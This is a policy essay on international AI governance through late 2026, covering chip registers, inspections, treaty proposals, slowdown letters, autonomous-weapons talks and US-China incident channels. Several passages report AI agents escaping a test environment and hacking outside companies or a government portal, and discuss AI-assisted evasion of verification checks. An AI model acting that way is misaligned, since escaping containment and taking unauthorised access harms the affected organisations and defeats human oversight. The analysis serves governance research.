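Scholefield and colleagues rank four groups of verification methods by feasibility. Customs and financial intelligence are the easiest, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally monitoring devices built into chips. The easier methods reveal less. Customs records can show where chips went, but finding out what they are being used for takes an inspector or a device on the chip.

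A chip register would track each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. Each chip would have its own identity number, companies would report every transfer, and auditors would make random checks that chips were at their registered locations. Only about one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, so the register could leave out the chips in phones and laptops. The companies already have the means to do this, but an international register was still a proposal in 2025.

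Chips already sold are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to find them, because the risk depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring rather than their share of the total. If the world had ten million advanced chips and a register covered 99 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for the 90-day run calculated above.

Inspectors would learn from data-centre declarations where large groups of chips are and who uses them. Cloud companies could report how much compute each customer uses and check customers' identities, as banks do. Scholefield and colleagues consider these among the measures governments could introduce soon, at least within their own borders. As with New START's data exchanges, any site missing from the declarations would be suspicious, but someone would still have to find it.

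Remote sensing is one way to look for hidden data centres. Satellites can photograph construction and measure heat, and analysts can search for unusual electricity use, all with existing technology and without the other government's permission. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that detecting hidden data centres looks difficult and recommends tracking the chips instead. Remote sensing also cannot reveal what a known site is doing. As the New Indian Express article notes, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

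On-site inspection would help, but no international body inspects AI data centres today. Belfield would limit visits to the largest sites and have inspectors examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering, partly to protect trade secrets. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would initially need continuous physical access. The sampling arithmetic for plutonium stores applies here too. If an owner had tampered with 320 of a site's 100,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to examine about 930 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 320.

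Auditors could also use the chips themselves to check compliance. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a chip a computing task at a random time, and a late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with undeclared work. A similar test can help locate a chip, because a signal takes longer to return from farther away. Stronger controls would limit how many chips an owner can link together, or stop a chip from working unless its permit is renewed regularly. Scholefield and colleagues say these mechanisms need more research and might require replacing or modifying chips already in use. Scher and colleagues point out that some owners could also avoid a new check by refusing to update the chip's software.

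According to the *Mechanisms* report, research on such devices would have to start well before a treaty needs them, and devices able to withstand a highly capable AI may be very difficult to build. This difficulty is a problem for an agreement about AI because the parties with the strongest models would also have the best help in evading the checks.

The remaining check, protected whistleblowers, needs no new technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Since January 2026, California has protected employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. But an engineer who would go to prison for talking to foreign inspectors will probably say nothing, so a lack of reports from that country would be weak evidence that it was complying. An agreement could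 guarantee private interviews and a safe place to live abroad, though governments would be less willing to accept these terms the more they had to hide.

### An inspection agency that controls access to chips

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safety standards, monitor whether companies and countries follow them, and help more countries use frontier AI. The agency would develop gradually. National safety institutes would test models and share results, governments would turn the best methods into common standards, and monitoring would start with published documents before moving to data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to take part, because its members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

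The chip agreement needs only a few members, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Countries cannot easily stockpile enough chips to ignore the agreement, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

However, Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China. It could prevent other countries from becoming havens for unsafe training, but it would do little to end a race between the United States and China. China might reasonably see it as a more permanent form of the existing export controls. Belfield replies that those controls already deny China advanced chips, and that the new agreement would at least offer a way to regain access in return for verified safeguards. This is a fair answer as long as China wants foreign chips more than independence from them.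 In 2024 Belfield thought a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, and the offer will be worth less as China gets closer to having one.

### A treaty that allows training unless it looks too dangerous

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would have to include the United States and China. Developers could train models above a compute threshold unless a government safety institute found the risk unacceptable, in which case the state would have to make sure they paused. The institutes would set the threshold and test models during training, with access to some or all of their internal workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developers' security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Unlike several earlier proposals, it would not give an international laboratory special permission to train larger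 models than anyone else.

The decision to pause would rely on tests that cannot settle whether a model is safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's results, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. The British government's AI Security Institute says its evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A worrying result can be ambiguous too, because a model that answers biology questions well may still not help an amateur make a weapon.

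Scholefield and colleagues respond by adding other checks to the tests. The institutes could require a safety case, in which the developer uses several kinds of evidence to show that the risk stays below a set level. The security and management audits would also continue whatever the tests found. These checks would probably catch careless developers, but they offer less protection against a government that wants its own companies to win, because institutes may be able to test most deeply only the models developed in their own countries. China would then have to trust an American institute's judgement of an American model, and the United States would face the same problem with Chinese models. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body carry out inspections, which would help only if that body could also examine the evidence behind a decision not to pause.

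### A halt to the development of superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction if developers built it too early. They want to stop its development, potentially for decades. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed and utilisation used above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level, but could reach the level that requires approval in 18 days.

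The agreement would also prohibit some research, since better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on compute. Inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods, and members would use sanctions, and eventually more forceful action, against anyone still working towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

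Leaving the chips in place is a serious weakness, because a government that abandoned the agreement might make dangerous progress before anyone could stop it. A data centre with 100,000 chips could pass the banned level in about seven hours, though nobody knows how much more computing superintelligence would take. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories would lengthen the warning time to perhaps a decade or more, but it would also end the safe uses they want to preserve. They believe strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Their approach relies heavily on quick political decisions, which can fail even when inspectors do their job, as the North Korean case shows.

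Critics also object to the surveillance, because a government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence could concentrate power much more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. They admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to agree to a halt, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

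### Deterrence through sabotage

Governments might also try to restrain each other without a treaty by threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No government would have to sign anything or admit inspectors, which is an advantage when they distrust one another.

But a threat of sabotage could start the conflict it is meant to prevent. A government might attack a harmless project because it misread what was happening inside a data centre. It could also blame a rival for damage that no state had ordered. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. During a crisis, officials could easily mistake an incident like that for a foreign attack.

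Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce this danger by making clear in advance which projects would provoke sabotage, which might prevent some misunderstandings, and by building data centres far from cities, which would save lives if an attack happened. But a government would need much the same information that treaty inspectors would collect to tell an acceptable project from a threatening one, and it would have to get that information by spying. Another proposal that Hatz reviews, by Baum and colleagues, would instead deter attacks on essential AI infrastructure by threatening retaliation, so that rival AI powers could coexist. If that threat worked, it would protect the data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep vulnerable.

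### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (6abc, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Nolan describes the letter as a request for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, although 6abc's headline presents it as a call for a slowdown.

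OpenAI itself endorsed the aim in a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slows down alone expects to lose customers and investors to the others. The two states deciding whether to race face the same problem.

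Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models now, without halting it. His reasons were recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and the attack by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

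Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their standards and pace with government support. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to permanent inspectors that any of the companies has accepted. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that the evaluators had begun work. The essay also called for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

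The evaluators have apparently received less access so far than Amodei promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi attributes this to the companies' need to protect their intellectual property. If American companies hesitate to show their secrets to evaluators they chose themselves, they will presumably resist Chinese inspectors much more strongly. The speed limit would also be hard to verify, because nobody can yet measure self-improvement from outside a company. The New Indian Express article says Amodei offered the SALT missile agreements as a model, but satellites could count the missiles.

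Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was leading the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would probably benefit from a slowdown that preserved its lead. That is a good reason to have governments set the pace, as Amodei partly accepts in his November essay, but it does not make the risks he describes less real.

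### Whether slowing down would give a rival the lead

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei shares much of this concern about losing the race and considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wants any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China, and that he supports tighter controls on chips to help maintain that lead.

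How much time a country can safely gain by slowing AI development alone depends on the size of its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If American developers instead continued at half speed while Chinese ones moved at the previous American pace, the lead would last a year. But the Americans would make six months' progress in that year, so they would still gain only six months. On these assumptions, gaining Amodei's extra year or two without falling behind would require either a larger American lead, which thezvi believes exists, or Chinese participation.

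The harm from losing the lead is also less certain than Trump's slogan implies. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Military power also depends on factories, energy and alliances. These questions carry more weight for a brief Chinese lead in chatbots than for a lead in AI that can improve itself without human help.

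Trying to slow AI development and widen the American lead at the same time may make an agreement harder to reach. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, which resembles the Soviet reaction to the Baruch Plan. The New Indian Express article describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In one outcome, the leading country pauses and the country behind speeds up to overtake it. The country behind stops doing this if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but having fewer chips does not stop it. If that is right, detailed evidence about incidents like the July attack might do more to persuade Beijing than tighter export controls. Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such evidence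 with China.

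## Negotiations on military AI up to November 2026

Governments have spent much more time on autonomous weapons than on any proposed limit on chips or training runs. They began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 21 November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work out an "instrument" and left open whether it would be legally binding. Smaller groups of states have signed voluntary principles on military AI. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI's risks and to set up a channel for incidents, while the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips.

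### A convention in which any member can say no

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It covers conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). It has five protocols so far, which set the rules for different kinds of weapons, and each binds only the states that accept it.

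A state that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could refuse to join it. But the parties adopt protocols by consensus, so that state could also block it for everyone else. Consensus requires only that no government formally objects, and negotiators usually achieve this by removing whatever would provoke an objection.

The parties have sometimes reached agreement under this rule. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had made much use of them. The following year they could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. Those governments concluded a ban in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China.

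### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's members are government delegations, not independent scientists. They met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who wrote a draft and revised it during the talks. They adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after he officially stopped the clock to give them more time.

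In paragraph 25, the experts describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, with fatal results, without its operator intervening. In den Bosch told the delegations that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended, according to a UN transcript. A weapon built to destroy vehicles would presumably qualify if it could also kill people in this way. He also distinguished between attacks in which the planners pick out a particular enemy formation themselves and attacks in which they specify a type of target, such as tanks, and leave the weapon to select which ones to hit. In the second case, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

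The international lawyer Aurel Sari thinks this description leaves important questions open. His *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, a phrase that still appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The final version covers components "operating together", which is looser. The old wording would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor might find a target, another confirm it and a third system fire, with the roles changing from minute to minute. Under the new wording, each might be part of an autonomous weapon because it could contribute to an attack. In den Bosch said the meaning had not changed, but a government that must legally review its new weapons would need to know which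 parts to review.

The rest of the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, restricts systems that cannot comply, and covers risk reduction and accountability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the provisions that Russia, the United States and others succeeded in weakening. The final text no longer mentions ethics, or the design and development of weapons. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which matter because a commander can hardly judge whether an attack will be lawful without some idea of what the weapon will do. The experts kept a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects, which partly addresses the same concern.

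Even the states that accepted the report disagreed about what it meant. Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations, that "must" referred only to duties each state already had, and that human control did not mean constant direct control. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. A week later, Austria called for treaty negotiations based on the same text.

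### Who wants a treaty

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations before the November conference, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Austria's delegate argued that another round of discussion would not resolve any of the issues the experts had left open, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain weapons that target people.

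The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has the most developed legal argument. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. But the law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, and both judgements depend on those details. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. These rules would still allow, for example, a ship's automatic defences against incoming missiles. In August 2026 the ICRC published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain (ICRC 2026).

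Russia holds that existing humanitarian law already applies in full and that nobody has made a convincing case for more. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Israel has similarly argued that existing law is enough and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. The United States has generally preferred voluntary standards and national policies to a treaty. Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group, also counts India among the main opponents of negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). China welcomed the September report and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, without committing to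 either side.

Russia is right that existing law covers these weapons. But if each state decides for itself how much control is enough, its rivals learn nothing about what its weapons will do, and an arms race can continue while every participant claims to comply. The opponents could argue more strongly that a drone's software is hard to inspect, and that a treaty nobody can verify might bind mainly the countries that intended to obey it anyway.

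News reports give different numbers of supporters because they count different commitments. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). A year earlier, the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a more cautious text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Voting for a resolution commits a government to little, since it creates no legal duty.

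About 100 states backed binding rules within a short time, according to *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had expressly supported moving to negotiations, up from 42 a year before. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, so they could have started drafting a treaty if the CCW made decisions by majority vote.

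### The night of 20 November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and some formal meetings were cancelled because of disputes over procedure. The rest of the bargaining took place largely in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a Lex International newsletter, gives the fullest account. It is partly second-hand and its publisher clearly wants a treaty, but the sequence of drafts it describes agrees with what officials said afterwards.

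Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of this proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, the experts would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

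The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He said the work would clarify which weapons states could prohibit and which they could regulate. The experts may also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Anews reported that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open".

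The decision is a small advance, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument and this one covers the instrument itself. But the opponents gave up very little, because Russia or the United States can reject a binding protocol under the same rule if the experts recommend one in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the mine ban. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and Britain also prefers to keep the work in the CCW, which combines legal, military and technical expertise. A treaty without the main producers could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, but it would do much less to protect a country that expects to fight a non-member. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine ban because of the threat from Russia, which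 has never joined it.

### Voluntary principles and who signed them

Some states have agreed on voluntary standards for military AI. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it revised the text that November. Endorsing states say they will review new systems for legality, give senior officials oversight of the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia were not among them.

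The first American draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised declaration left this out. Some nuclear powers are wary of international texts on the subject. In 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 118 to 9 for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and the United Nations listed France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among the opponents.

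The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both the United States and China endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

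The texts became more specific between the first two summits, which may explain part of the decline, but American policy had also changed by the third. The principles remain useful to the countries that signed. Allies that test weapons in similar ways can share results and operate together more safely, and officials who want better testing can cite their government's promise. But nobody checks compliance, and China learns nothing about American weapons when Germany signs.

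### What Trump and Xi agreed, on paper and by report

The United States and China have also made promises directly to each other. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment covered the decision to launch, but not the AI that might interpret satellite images or recommend a response beforehand. Neither side agreed to let the other verify compliance. The commitment also required little of either government, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision.

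The next written commitments followed Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced both as well, but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two texts. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November 2026, while the State Council said it would take place in November.

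The two texts agree, which is good evidence that both governments accepted the dialogue and the channel. The governments did not publish rules for either. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

The evidence for what happened at the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is weaker because the public has only one participant's description of an oral understanding. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the following day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, according to a Reuters account carried by The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported the next week that the agreement did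 not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

Bessent also described it in two ways that are not equivalent. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an offensive using a thousand drones that choose their own targets, the order would satisfy the second version, but each drone's decision to attack would violate the first. "Involved" is also vague, because it could mean an officer who studies each target or one who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour.

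Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. The experts in Geneva had been trying to do roughly that. Yet the day after Bessent spoke, the American delegation in Geneva was still resisting a mandate for binding rules. The two positions are compatible if the United States would make a general promise to China but not accept legal limits on its own weapons. Trump had said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

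### How a hotline or an incident agreement helps

An incident channel addresses the danger of mistaking an accident for an attack, which is different from the danger that a limit on weapons addresses. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews.com. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the intrusion was a company's mistake or an American intelligence operation.

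The best-known precedent is the Moscow-Washington hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two leaders could take many hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages give translators time and leave less room for misunderstanding. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why American aircraft were flying towards the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not assume the United States was joining the war.

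The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea went further by changing how crews behaved before an incident. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with two Soviet ships in two days. Under the agreement, ships watching each other kept a safe distance, did not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other, and used common signals. Each country gave notice of dangerous exercises, and naval officers met every year to review incidents. Both navies wanted to avoid losing ships in accidents, and dangerous encounters became less common, although the agreement did not reduce the size of either navy.

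The same reasoning applies to AI in the model of two states deciding whether to race, where false accusations make restraint less attractive. If the chance of a false accusation is 20 per cent, the chance of detecting real cheating must be at least 60 per cent for restraint to be the better choice. A channel that halved false accusations to 10 per cent would lower this threshold only modestly, to 55 per cent, and states would still need another way to detect cheating.

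A message through the channel also has to contain something the other side can check. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. A simple denial tells them almost nothing, because a guilty government would deny it too. Now suppose an innocent government would supply convincing technical records 90 per cent of the time, while a guilty one could fake them 30 per cent of the time. If the records arrive, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to about 8 per cent:

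(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08

If they don't arrive, it rises to about 64 per cent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate a drawback of having a channel. Once officials expect an explanation, they see silence as a sign of guilt. The two governments would do well to agree in advance on which records to send and how quickly to produce them.

They might also borrow more from the 1972 agreement than from the hotline. For example, they could promise to keep cyber tests away from each other's power grids, notify each other when a company loses control of an agent, and have technical officials meet each year to review incidents. These commitments would give the September agreement some of the content it lacks. Companies would have to report incidents to their own governments first, because a president can only explain an intrusion he knows about. Other authorities would be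 responsible for repairing the damage to banks or hospitals.

A channel does not help if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. It may also be too slow for an attack that spreads through computer networks in minutes, and neither government can use it to stop an AI agent that its makers no longer control. It does not settle the disputes that cause incidents, such as the disagreement over the right to sail in the Black Sea that led two Soviet warships to deliberately bump two American ones there in 1988. It also sets no limit on the weapons either side may build, so both could use it faithfully throughout an arms race.

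### Chip export controls as one-sided limits

The United States has limited Chinese AI without an agreement. Since October 2022, its Commerce Department has required companies to get a licence before selling the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, which gives Washington influence over factories in Taiwan.

The October 2023 rule defined an advanced chip partly by its total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), compared with a threshold of 4,800. The limit is therefore countable, as arms control requires, but only one side accepts it and the United States can change it at any time.

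The United States has repeatedly changed its controls on chip exports to China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the money. On 16 November 2026, three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The Straits Times reported that the new steps restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The overseas restrictions address a gap in the controls, because a Chinese developer can train a model on chips in another country without importing any. Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own.

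Supporters of export controls argue that they create bargaining power, because the United States can offer access to chips in return for limits on AI. In the two-state model, this could work as follows. Suppose access is worth x to China, and the United States provides it as long as China appears to be holding back. If both countries hold back, China gets 3 + x. If China cheats, it gets 5 + x if undetected, but only 1 if the United States detects the cheating and cuts off the chips. China then does better by holding back if the chance of detection, p, exceeds 2/(4 + x). This threshold falls from 50 per cent without the offer to 40 per cent if access is worth 1.

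However, this calculation assumes that the United States also holds back. If the United States keeps racing, China gets only x, the value of the chips, for restraint and 1 for racing openly, so one-sided limits would fail even with perfect detection unless x were greater than 1. Threatening to withhold chips also gives leverage only if China believes that complying would end the threat. So far Washington has traded access to chips for revenue and changed its terms for commercial and political reasons. It has not published an offer that links chips to verified limits on AI.

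The argument that export controls deepen the race starts from China's suspicion that the United States wants to preserve its lead. Bessent must have strengthened that suspicion when he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials then have more reason to race and to spend heavily on their own chip industry. If that industry succeeds, x shrinks and American leverage shrinks with it. An international chip register would also become harder to build, because China would control a second supply chain.

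But without the controls, China might have raced just as hard, and with better chips. Its government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the controls began in 2022, though they probably made that goal more urgent. Bessent thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States still has something valuable to offer, and the controls slow Chinese developers. But if Washington wants to trade chips for limits, it has more to gain by making a specific proposal soon than by tightening the controls and waiting.

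The export controls are also the only current limit in this field with much enforcement. American officials can refuse licences, inspect shipments and prosecute smugglers. They use these powers to stop China from getting chips, not to find out how China or the United States uses the chips it already has.

| Instrument | Parties | Subject | Legal force | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW mandate, November 2026 | 128 states | An instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, due within two years | Decision to continue work; the instrument's force is undecided | None so far |
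| General Assembly committee resolution, October 2026 | 163 states in favour, 5 against | Call to negotiate on autonomous weapons | Recommendation | None |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | Responsible military use of AI and autonomy | Voluntary | None |
| REAIM text, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 states, without the United States or China | Principles for military AI | Voluntary | None |
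| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise in both published accounts | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Exchanges on AI's risks and benefits; communication about incidents | Political agreement in parallel statements | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | Human involvement in military decisions or major operations | Oral; no published text | None |
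| US chip export controls, since 2022 | United States alone | Chinese access to advanced chips | Binding under American law | Licences, shipment checks and prosecutions |

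## A stability board for AI crises, modelled on the Financial Stability Board

The US-China incident channel would help the two governments explain incidents to each other, but someone would also have to organise the response if AI agents damaged banks, hospitals or networks in several countries. Bremmer and Suleyman propose a Geotechnology Stability Board to do this, modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB has no treaty behind it and cannot compel anyone, but large banks hold billions of dollars in extra capital under rules it helped to spread.

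### How the FSB gets results without a treaty

The Group of Seven set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. In April 2009, during the global financial crisis, the G20 replaced it with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which has more members and a broader mandate. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions belong to the FSB, including those of the United States and China. So do the IMF, the World Bank and the committees that write international standards for banks, insurers and securities markets.

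Members of the FSB decide by consensus under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), which creates no legal rights or obligations. The FSB's articles of association (2013) let members stay out of any decision that conflicts with their own laws.

One committee of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) looks for weaknesses in the financial system and proposes remedies. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, headed it in April 2026. According to Claims Journal (2026), the FSB was collecting information from its members that month on the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model so that regulators elsewhere could judge the danger of autonomous cyberattacks.

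When the members agree on a standard, each applies it through its own law. They also commit to peer reviews, in which officials from other countries check what they have done. A government that falls behind risks embarrassment and awkward questions from investors, but no penalty from the FSB.

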